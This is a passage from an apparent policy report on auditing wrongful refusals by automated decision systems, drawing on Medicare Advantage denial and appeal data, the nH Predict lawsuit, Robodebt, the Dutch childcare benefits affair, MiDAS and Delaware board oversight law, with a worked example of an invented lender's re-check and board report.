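| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Denials appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Appeals won in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Denials never appealed | about 3.6 million | 88.5% of denials |

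Appeals succeeded 81% of the time, but successful appeals amounted to only 9% of all denials, so the overturn rate doesn't show that insurers usually refuse care wrongly. Rates differ widely between companies. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, while Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials. Kaiser's lower overturn rate could mean that its refusals were sounder, or that it was less willing to reverse them.

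### The inspector general's re-check

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US health department, examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials. OIG drew the sample from every denial that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, then removed three cases that did not qualify. Coding experts checked each remaining case against Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors examined the medical records where the answer depended on clinical need.

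OIG estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. That is about 1,630 of the 12,273 denials that week. Within three months, insurers had reversed about 340 of those 1,630 denials, mostly after appeals, leaving roughly four in five unreversed. In the sample, every patient who had appealed such a denial won.

The insurers' trade body, America's Health Insurance Plans, called the findings misleading. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that the group pointed to plans' 95% approval rate for requests in 2018. That figure is relevant to how often members are refused, but not to whether the refusals were right. OIG calculated that, at the same weekly rate, the 15 insurers would have refused nearly 85,000 requests that met the rules over a year.

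#### Why 13% and 81% differ

The percentages have different denominators, since OIG sampled from all denials and the overturn rate covers only those that were appealed. Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they think they can win.

An appeal can also succeed because of documents that the insurer did not have before, whereas OIG's reviewers worked from the records on file. And an insurer may reverse a denial for reasons other than error. If it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's star rating, the government's public quality score. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to concede them.

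OIG's method probably made its estimate too low. The coding experts saw the insurer's reasons, which may have swayed them. OIG also normally counted a denial as correct if one doctor thought the care unnecessary, but counted care as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed. The estimate could instead be too high, because some insurers had applied internal criteria stricter than Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before a scan, and OIG could not tell from CMS guidance whether this was allowed.

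A committee that wants to know how many refusals were wrong should use a re-check like OIG's. The overturn rate is better as an alarm, because it is available every month and a committee can split it by service or contractor at little cost. Two OIG reports from June 2026 show the value of doing so. They cover post-acute care, which patients need after a hospital stay, and KFF sets out their results:

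| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The lowest denial rate occurred alongside the highest overturn rate. Insurers reversed about 17% of all skilled nursing denials on appeal, already more than the share of denials that the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) found to be wrong across all services in 2019. OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concluded that some patients had been refused care they needed, and raised concerns about the denials nobody appealed. Insurers refused 40% of skilled nursing requests from nursing home residents, compared with 11% from everyone else. Part of that gap may have a legitimate reason, and OIG asked CMS to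 find out.

Patients who win their appeals can still lose time and money because of the first refusal. It delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

### The Senate inquiry and the nH Predict lawsuit

A US Senate subcommittee investigated whether insurers had used algorithms to refuse more care. The American Academy of Audiology's *AI and Algorithms Behind Surge in Medicare Advantage Care Denials* reports that the subcommittee requested data from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members, and reviewed more than 280,000 documents. The subcommittee's 2024 report found that the companies refused post-acute care at much higher rates than other care between 2019 and 2022. The denial rate for all services did not show this difference, and it fell from 7.4% in 2022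 to 6.4% in 2023.

The Academy's title attributes the surge to AI, but a rise in refusals after a company automates its reviews does not prove that the software caused it, because the company may have tightened its criteria at the same time. A committee could separate the two effects by running old cases through the new process, or by having staff decide a random share of new cases without the tool.

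The lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how many days of care a patient should need, is the best-known attempt to hold an insurer to account for such software. Its most quoted claim is that the tool has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which would mean that of every 10,000 patients, about 20 appealed and 18 won, and the other 9,980 decisions were not examined.

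OIG's June 2026 findings are firmer evidence about naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict. NaviHealth handled half of the requests for skilled nursing that OIG studied. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers made the decision themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. These figures do not show that nH Predict caused the refusals, because they concern admission to a facility, while the tool predicts how long patients should stay. The 18% appeal rate across all insurers is far above the 0.2% in the complaint, which may cover other decisions or count appeals differently.

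UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its Optum division said that the tool only helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow CMS criteria and the plan's terms. The legal dispute is narrower than the public one. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents saying that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that software made the decisions, even if many of them were medically sound.

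The court has not ruled on that question. In March 2026 it granted, at least in part, the plaintiffs' requests for six of the seven categories of documents they sought (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. By August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against claims for overpaid premiums (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The internal documents may eventually show how closely coverage followed the predictions, which appeal figures cannot show.

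### What insurers began to publish in March 2026

A 2024 CMS rule requires insurers in several government programmes to post prior authorisation figures on their websites every year. The first figures, for 2025, were due by 31 March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from 14 of the largest insurers. The table shows the results for standard (non-urgent) requests. Medicaid is the public programme for people on low incomes, and the Marketplace sells individual policies under the Affordable Care Act.

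| Programme | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Only Medicare Advantage sends every upheld denial to an independent reviewer, which may help to explain its higher overturn rate.

The Medicare Advantage denial rates of 7.7% for 2024 and 12% for 2025 can't be used to measure a rise in denials, because the 2024 rate pools all requests, while the 2025 rate covers the largest insurers and weights each by its membership. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives a million requests and denies 13%, and the other receives three million and denies 4%. Pooling the requests gives a denial rate of about 6%, but weighting by membership gives 8.5%.

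The rule requires percentages but not the counts behind them, which can mislead. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance had three times as many requests per member, so both companies issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected a thousand or received none.

Insurers also do not have to give reasons for denials or report results by type of care, so an average would hide the skilled nursing figures above. The required figures exclude prescription drugs, do not compare groups of patients, and do not identify the decisions that software made. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* adds that the data do not show whether a denial was appropriate under the patient's policy.

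CMS has begun to fill some of these gaps. In its July 2026 template, it says it expects insurers to give numerators and denominators, though these remain optional. A proposed rule would make the counts compulsory, extend them to drugs, and require insurers to report how many requests remain denied after appeal. It would not require a breakdown by type of care, which CMS plans to collect separately from Medicare Advantage insurers starting in 2027. A bill in Congress would make those insurers report how many requests they denied using technology such as AI. None of these changes would replace a re-check, because they only count insurers' decisions and don't assess whether those decisions were right.

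### How to run a re-check

Any organisation that refuses people under stated criteria can re-check those refusals. It needs only the case files and people qualified to judge them, and it doesn't have to grant new loans or treatments.

1. **List every refusal in a fixed period.** The list should include people whom the system ranked too low for anyone to consider, and cases that nobody appealed.
2. **Draw cases at random.** Small groups need oversampling, as they do in random acceptance.
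3. **Hide the original decision.** Someone outside the review removes the score, the result and the stated reason from each file. Approved cases should be mixed in, because reviewers who know that every case was a refusal can guess the answer.
4. **Have two people judge each file separately.** They apply the written criteria to the evidence available on the day of the decision, and a third person settles disagreements in either direction. This avoids the imbalance in OIG's panel.
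5. **Report errors by group and by cause, and correct them.** One insurer in OIG's sample traced a refused payment to software that had picked the wrong tax number for a provider, and told OIG that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

Suppose the lender does this for its second quarter, with 200 refusals from each group. The table shows the results alongside its appeals. Group B filed only five appeals.

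| Second quarter | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 3,400 | 600 |
| Appealed | 95 | 5 |
| Won on appeal | 57 (60%) | 3 (60%) |
| Re-checked | 200 | 200 |
| Wrongly refused, among those re-checked | 16 (8%) | 60 (30%) |
| Estimated wrong refusals in the whole group | 272 | 180 |

Both groups have the same overturn rate, so a board that saw only appeals would have no reason to suspect a difference. The re-check shows that the lender misapplied its criteria to group B almost four times as often as to group A. The margins of error, about four percentage points for group A and six for group B, are too small to explain the gap. The lender wrongly refused about 450 people in total, or 11% of those it declined.

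The estimate of 450 counts only people who met the lender's existing criteria. A re-check cannot show whether those criteria are too strict, which is why the estimate is so far below the 3,400 who would have repaid. It also misses anything the form left no room for, such as the reason for a drop in income. The lender can check for this by phoning some of the sampled applicants to ask what the form left out, but only after the reviewers have recorded their verdicts on the original file.

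## How findings travel to the board, and where they have stopped

The lender's re-check suggests that it wrongly refused 30% of the people it declined in group B, compared with 8% in group A. The analyst who calculated those figures probably does not report to the board. Several other people handle the figures first, and each can merge them with other figures, condense them or leave them out.

### The route from the lending team to the board

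*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the traditional division of this work, known as the three lines of defence. The business team that deals with customers manages its own risks. A separate risk and compliance function advises on the rules and checks that the team follows them. Internal audit assesses both independently and reports directly to the board. Many organisations now also have an AI committee, and most large boards have a committee for risk or audit. The table shows how the invented lender could divide responsibility for its figures on declined applicants.

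| Who | What they own | What they tend to lose | What should make them escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending team | The record of every case: group, score, result | Group figures, if they report only totals | A group's approval rate falls by five points in a quarter; the supplier changes the model |
| Risk and compliance | The impact ratio, the re-check and the thresholds | Single quarters and small groups, merged into averages | A ratio below 0.8 that chance is unlikely to explain |
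| Internal audit | Tests of whether the figures are complete and correct | Systems outside the year's audit plan | Missing cases; a threshold that someone changed without approval |
| AI committee | The full outcome report, and the power to restrict the system | The reasons behind a red, amber or green rating | A gap still unexplained after a quarter; an overdue action |
| Board committee | The judgement on whether managers have responded adequately | Systems rated green | A probable breach of the law; serious harm to customers |
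| Full board | The number of wrongful refusals the lender is prepared to risk | Most of the above | A decision to stop the system or tell a regulator |

Internal audit's direct access to the board matters most when managers would prefer not to pass a finding on. If every figure has to go through the lending team's own managers, any one of them can keep it from the board.

Automation weakens the first line in particular. Caetano and colleagues point out that developers and software replace staff who used to apply common sense to individual customers. A loan officer who had to refuse several people for the same odd reason might mention it to a manager, but if a scoring model refused them, nobody would notice unless someone had set up a check. Auditors who are used to asking staff why they made a decision may also find that the software kept no record of the reasons.

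The AI committee can be a bottleneck. Five of the eight review boards that Hadley and colleagues studied relied on volunteers. One interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from them because reviewing algorithms came second to their main jobs.

### How the figures change on the way up

Averaging results over several quarters can unintentionally hide a problem from the board. Suppose the lender's risk function reports to the board committee every six months. Over the first two quarters, the lender approved 11,000 of 18,000 applicants from group A (61%) and 1,000 of 2,000 from group B (50%). The impact ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths test, although it was 0.64 in the second quarter. If the year had three quarters like the first and one like the second, the annual ratio would be 0.91. By the time the average fell below 0.8, the lender would have been refusing group B at the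 higher rate for months.

The choice of threshold can have the same effect. If the lending team sets its own alert at an overall approval rate below 55%, both quarters are rated green. An alert set at an impact ratio below 0.6 would not go off in the second quarter either. The team may have chosen these numbers in good faith, but it has an interest in avoiding alerts. The FCA found that some board papers used thresholds the firms could not justify. The risk function should therefore set the threshold before the results come in and record why it chose it.

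Pay and targets influence what people choose to report. A lending manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans met the same target in both quarters, because the lender approved 6,000 people each time. A manager judged on defaults can improve that figure by refusing more people, including good customers. Risk and compliance practitioners told Caetano and colleagues that many organisations have unspoken incentives to under-report risk. Someone other than the manager who benefits needs to be responsible for the figures on refusals.

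When a vendor withholds scores or changes a model without notice, nobody at the lender can supply the missing information. Before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power, the lender should ask for the scores of all applicants (including those it declines), advance notice of model changes, and permission for an auditor to test the model. If the vendor refuses, the committee should tell the board which questions it can't answer as a result.

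### Robodebt: legal advice and tribunal rulings

Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared that with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. The software would assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight and calculate that she had unreported income while on benefits. The government would demand money back unless she could show otherwise.

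The scheme reclaimed payments instead of refusing applications, but the people affected were much like declined applicants, because software had classed them as ineligible and few of them contested it. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

#### What Cabinet was not told

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy, and the Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces what each knew. In 2014, Social Services obtained legal advice that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with social security law. SBS reported that one of the department's former directors told a hearing the advice was "black and white". A review by one of the department's lawyers found no evidence that it had shared the advice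 with Human Services before the scheme started, although Social Services officials did raise concerns in early 2015.

In March 2015 the proposal went to the Cabinet committee that approves spending. It mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. It was one of 51 proposals for the social services budget alone, and ministers met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. They worked from the finance department's summaries and usually gave little attention to the attached proposals.

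The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official at the department running the scheme had intentionally misled colleagues in the policy department, who were preparing the proposal, about averaging. It also found that an official in the policy department had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The Commission referred neither official for prosecution, because it lacked admissible evidence. It cleared the four other people referred to it. One was the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet, whom it cleared because he was entitled to rely on his departments' advice.

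#### Rulings that nobody had to pass on

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against welfare decisions, gave the government another warning. According to Royal Commission findings reported by The Canberra Times, in 431 cases from 2016 onwards the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging. In another 114 cases it accepted averaging, but without considering the relevant law. The department therefore lost about four in five of the cases in which the tribunal ruled on averaging.

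Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. Hearings at this level were private. An appeal to the next level would have made the findings public, but the department did not appeal and continued to use averaging.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key ruling, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Even if that is true, somebody could have sorted the decisions by subject and counted how many the department had lost. Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. Because so few people appealed, each ruling on the method was evidence about a very large number who had not.

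#### Advice left in draft

In 2018 an article by Carney and another tribunal ruling prompted the policy department to consult outside solicitors. In August the solicitors gave draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. The Royal Commission later found that the in-house legal teams of both departments were "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*).

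In March 2019, a government solicitor advised the department running the robodebt scheme that the scheme was probably unlawful. The department then dropped its claim against Madeleine Masterton, who had challenged her debt in the Federal Court, so the court never ruled on averaging in her case. The scheme continued for months afterwards, as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports.

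The delay greatly increased the number of people affected. The Royal Commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews of welfare recipients before that date and more than 900,000 after it.

Most of these warnings reached officials who could understand them but stopped before they reached someone who would end the scheme. Deception accounts for part of this, and a better reporting form does not prevent people from lying. But officials also had too much freedom to decide what to pass on. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended rules that would limit this freedom:

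- The policy department should identify all significant tribunal decisions and bring them to the attention of its secretary, the department's most senior official.
- Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department should either have it finalised or record why it decided not to.
- Proposals to Cabinet should include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law.

An equivalent rule for the lender would send every successful court claim about a refusal to the board committee, whether or not the managers think it important.

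### The Dutch childcare benefits affair: a memo that stayed in one office

The Dutch tax authority stopped the childcare benefits of tens of thousands of families and demanded earlier payments back, often after accusing them of fraud on weak evidence. The parliamentary inquiry's report is titled *Ongekend onrecht*, or "unprecedented injustice" (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020). The authority used a risk-scoring model to choose some applications for checks, but the cases discussed here, known as CAF-11 Hawaï, began with local health service reports about a childminding agency, so they are evidence about reporting lines rather than software.

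On 8 March 2017 the country's highest administrative court upheld a ruling in favour of one of these parents. Two days later Sandra Palmen, who coordinated legal and technical standards in the authority's benefits office, wrote a memo advising the office to compensate the parents. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021) traces what happened to the memo after that, using interviews with 38 people and the digital files of 53.

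A member of the office's management team called the memo important but asked for one sentence to be changed. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to fight the parent's case, and that she would have advised against it. The new version said only that the office could or should have made a different choice. The team discussed the memo on 14 March at an away day, not a regular meeting, and nobody sent it to the team's secretary for filing. The memo did not show a date, author or addressee.

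The managers responded to the memo by setting up one group to improve the office's procedures and another to negotiate with the parents' lawyer. But the office insisted that parents hand over documents before it would compensate them, the lawyer objected, and by June 2017 the talks had stalled. PwC found no sign that the memo left the benefits office before June 2019.

#### Why later searches missed it

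In autumn 2018, the tax authority's IT auditors searched only file and folder names for documents about the case, and did not find the memo. In June 2019 the junior minister responsible asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. Palmen sent the memo to a colleague, and staff mentioned it in a draft factsheet. Three days later they replaced that factsheet with one on another subject. Some interviewees thought this was because the memo had never reached the most senior officials.

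The same reasoning kept the memo from parliament. In August 2020 Palmen sent it to the official collecting documents for the inquiry. The official did not forward it, because the request covered only documents that had reached the deputy head of the tax authority or someone more senior. Such a search can find what senior people knew, but it misses every warning that never reached them. The memo became public only because members of parliament noticed the reference to it in the old draft factsheet and asked for it in October 2020.

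By then 24 employees had received it by email. PwC found no indication that the ministers or the two most senior officials had received it. That conclusion is uncertain because one member of the 2017 management team refused an interview and the junior minister did not allow a search of his private phone, which he said contained no work messages.

Reporting broke down between the benefits office's managers and the top of the tax authority. A later junior minister agreed that much misery could have been avoided if the office had done more in March 2017 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). It is less clear whether telling the ministry would have been enough, because senior people can also misjudge the warnings they receive. The national ombudsman published a critical report on the same cases in August 2017, but in March 2019 the junior minister then in office still believed that there had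 been signs of fraud by the parents.

### MiDAS: errors that nobody looked for in time

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a period when they had worked for only part of it. It then sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer used, and could find a claimant guilty of fraud for not replying. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum.

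The agency accused roughly 40,000 people of fraud in this way before it stopped making fully automated findings in 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

Less is publicly known about who in the agency saw which figures, but the clearest failure came at the first step, because the agency carried out this review only after it had stopped the automated findings. Until then, a usage report could have made the system look successful, since it produced more fraud findings and brought in more penalties. A very small check would have been enough to reveal the problem. With an error rate of 93%, a random sample of ten findings had a more than 99.9% chance of including at least six that were wrong.

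### A one-page outcome report for the lender

The lender could put its findings for the second quarter on one page. The committee in the last column is the AI committee.

| Line | Second quarter | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 10,000 completed applications (A 9,000, B 1,000); another 2,000 people abandoned the form (A 1,500, B 500) | Committee and board |
| Approved | A 5,600 (62%), B 400 (40%) | Committee and board |
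| Refused | A 3,400, B 600 | Committee and board |
| Change since last quarter | B's approval rate down from 60% to 40%; impact ratio down from 1.00 to 0.64; chance is not a plausible explanation | Committee and board |
| Refused although they met the criteria | About 450 (between 320 and 590) | Committee and board |
| Re-check results behind that estimate | 200 files from each group: 16 wrong in A (8%), 60 wrong in B (30%) | Committee; the board sees the two percentages |
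| Refused but would have repaid | About 3,400 of 4,000 (between 3,200 and 3,600), from 200 trial loans | Committee and board |
| Appeals | 100 appeals, 60 won (A 57 of 95, B 3 of 5) | Committee |
| Unknown | Why B's approval rate fell; why a third of B abandoned the form; how many of those refused in B would have repaid | Committee and board |
| Action and owner | Chief risk officer: get the supplier's record of model changes and explain the fall within 30 days. Head of lending: correct the 76 wrong refusals now, and look for others with the same cause | Committee and board |

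The two kinds of wrongful refusal need separate estimates because they call for different responses. If a refusal broke the lender's own criteria, managers should correct it without asking the board. Refusing fewer of the people who would have repaid means loosening those criteria and accepting more defaults, so the board should decide how far to go. The estimate from trial loans will arrive later than the re-check. The first version of the page should give the estimate's due date so that directors notice if it never comes.

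Directors can use the range after each estimate to judge how far to rely on it. A board that sees only "450" may treat a later figure of 500 as a deterioration, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

Appeals data stays with the committee because the overturn rate is 60% in both groups, which could falsely reassure directors who have only a minute to read it. The committee can use the individual appeals to find faults. It should also receive details that the board does not need, such as the model version and how the lender identified each applicant's group.

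When managers shorten the page for the board, they are most likely to cut the line about what is unknown, because it makes their work look unfinished. That line should reach the board as the risk function wrote it, without the lending team's edits.

### Objections to outcome reporting

#### Boards should not manage detail

Directors are badly placed to run a lending operation, so a board that debated individual refusals would do the managers' job poorly and neglect its own. The account of Robodebt supports this objection, because the Cabinet committee could not have investigated each of its proposals.

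But the short version the ministers relied on omitted the most important fact. A page with fixed lines makes such an omission easier to spot, and directors can use it without judging anyone's application. How many good customers to refuse to avoid a default is also a policy question, much like how much money the lender is prepared to lose.

The objection is stronger for an organisation with 60 automated systems, because its directors will not read 60 pages. The AI committee could read them all and send the board only the pages where a figure has crossed a threshold, with a list of the systems that have no outcome figures. The board then depends on the thresholds being sensible. Internal audit can reduce that risk by checking a few of the remaining systems at random each year, but directors will still have to trust other people's judgement about most of them.

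#### Measurement costs too much for small organisations

Even in larger organisations, Hadley and colleagues' interviewees described financial tensions as the greatest challenge to responsible AI work. A small lender may have no analyst and might be unable to afford 30 defaults on trial loans.

The lender can still re-check files. If two people each spend half an hour on each of 50 randomly chosen refusals a year, the work takes 50 hours. If they find five errors, the true error rate among refusals is probably between 4% and 21%, which is imprecise but enough to justify looking for the cause. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as about 6%. A failure on the scale of MiDAS would be obvious within the first ten files.

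Small organisations cannot get reliable comparisons between groups as easily. A lender with only ten applicants from a group can detect only a near-total exclusion. A trade association, or a supplier that serves many small lenders, could combine the lenders' figures, provided it also reported results for each lender where the numbers allowed. If neither will, a small lender has to rely on re-checks and on testing its application process with disabled people and others it might exclude. It should also tell its board that it can't rule out a moderate gap between groups.

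#### Recorded disparities can be used in court

A company's lawyers may advise against putting an impact ratio of 0.64 in writing, because a plaintiff could obtain it. That concern is realistic, since the court in the nH Predict lawsuit ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents.

Not calculating the ratio gives the lender limited protection, however. Its decisions are on file, and a claimant's expert who obtained them could often do the calculation. The lender would then learn of the gap in court, after refusing many more people, with no evidence that it had tried to find the cause or a fairer alternative. Robodebt's managers delayed a public ruling by not appealing against tribunal decisions and by dropping the claim against Masterton, but the number of people with a claim against the government kept growing. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement under which the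 government will pay A$475 million on top of about A$112 million distributed in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Lawyers can sometimes commission the analysis themselves so that it stays confidential. In the United States, this can protect their advice but generally not the underlying facts. It also adds another place where a finding can stop, as the 2018 draft advice did. If a company does this, the lawyers should have a fixed deadline for briefing the board committee.

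The objection remains strong when a company records a gap and then does nothing, because it has created evidence that it knew and may be worse off in court than a company that never looked. That is why the specimen page lists a named owner and a deadline for each action. But a company that expects few lawsuits and has no regulator asking for the figures may still find it cheaper not to measure, and appealing to its own interests is unlikely to change its mind.

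## Legal duties to report outcomes, and checks from outside

The law may require a company to measure its refusals even when it would be cheaper not to. The table shows, for each of ten legal regimes, whether anyone must monitor outcomes, whether that monitoring includes declined cases, whether anyone must split the results by group, and whether a governance body must receive them.

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Outcomes? | Declined cases? | By group? | Governance body? |
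|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Duty: in force, changes proposed | Yes | Unclear for refused applicants | Yes | Yes, at least once a year |
| US federal agencies' AI rules (M-25-21): in force | Yes, for high-impact systems | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| US prior-authorisation rule: in force | Only denial and appeal rates | Yes | No | No; insurers publish the rates |
| Delaware duty of oversight: in force | No set measure | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, but only on central risks |
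| US bank guidance on model risk (SR 26-2): not enforceable | Suggested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act: duties for hiring, credit and benefits start on 2 December 2027 | Yes | In the logs, but without later outcomes | Bias checks, but no regular report | No |
| Colorado's SB 26-189: starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it | No | Only through notices to individuals | No | No |
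| US insurance commissioners' model bulletin: in force in states that have issued it | Testing expected | Not stated | Testing for unfair discrimination, with no set measure | Indirectly, through managers who answer to the board |
| New York City's hiring-audit law: in force, weakly enforced | Selection rates, once a year | Yes | Yes, by sex and by race or ethnicity | No; employers publish a summary |
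| US mortgage disclosure: in force | The result of each application, but not repayment | Yes | Yes | No; regulators and the public receive it |

No regime has a clear yes in all four columns. The Consumer Duty comes closest, but a lender can interpret it as excluding people who never became customers. The figures produced under New York City's law and the mortgage rules include refused people, broken down by group, but directors see those figures only if they look them up or someone at the company passes them on.

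### Delaware's duty of oversight

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely determine what their directors must do to stay informed. The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that the court held that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the judge as calling a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

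In Stone v. Ritter (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach their duty of oversight by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring its warnings. Both require bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The court treated the breach as disloyalty to the company. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) points out that this exposes directors to personal liability, because company charters often excuse them from paying for careless mistakes but cannot excuse disloyalty.

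Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) is especially relevant to what information boards receive. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 three people died after eating its products, which were contaminated with listeria. The shareholders said the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results and inspection reports, but gave the board only some favourable information. Blue Bell argued that it had followed the food regulator's rules. The Supreme Court said this did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety, and let the case go ahead.

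In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers reported on it only when they chose to. The court refused to dismiss the claim, and the case settled for $237.5 million. The courts in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases ruled before any trial, so they assumed that the shareholders' account of the facts was true.

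A later Boeing case shows how well a reporting system can protect directors. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing plane above Portland, Oregon. Shareholders alleged that directors had failed to act on dozens of warnings. The court dismissed their claims on 13 August 2026, finding that the board had robust reporting mechanisms and had exercised business judgement, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), another law firm's memo reproduced on CLS Blue Sky Blog, concludes that liability is rare where board committees receive reports on the most important risks, respond to them and document what they did. Some claims still survive a motion to dismiss, including one from September 2025 involving a drug maker, described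 in Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026).

#### How far the duty reaches automated decisions

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The result of such a claim would depend partly on how central the AI system is to the company's business. Most of the invented lender's business is deciding whom to lend to, so its scoring model may well be as central as food safety was to Blue Bell. A tool that sorts job applications for an ice-cream maker is probably less central to that company's business.

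The nearest precedent is a case about SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers used to break into its customers' systems in 2020. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, notes that the court regarded cybersecurity as mission-critical for companies that provide online services. The court still dismissed the case in 2022. A board committee had gone more than two years without reporting to the full board on cybersecurity, which the judge considered poor oversight but not bad faith.

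The judge also noted that successful oversight claims have usually involved a company breaking the law. Refusing a good customer is usually legal, so the roughly 3,400 applicants the lender refused who would have repaid are mostly a commercial loss. The oversight duty is more relevant if the lender is refusing group B unlawfully, or if an insurer is denying claims it must pay.

Delaware law does not prescribe what a board report must contain. If the lender's directors receive a quarterly paper on completed model reviews that leaves out refusals, a shareholder would struggle to prove bad faith from that omission. The shareholder would have a stronger case if the directors had received the one-page outcome report, with its estimate that 30% of group B's refusals were wrong, and had done nothing for a year. Even then, the claim would belong to the company, so the people the lender refused could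 not bring it, and any damages would normally go to the company.

*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) notes that a case about McDonald's extended oversight duties to officers within their own areas, so a chief risk officer who knowingly withheld a serious finding might be liable. The post adds that companies increasingly use AI to monitor compliance and detect anomalies. A board could then be relying on one model to detect problems in another.

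### US bank guidance on model risk

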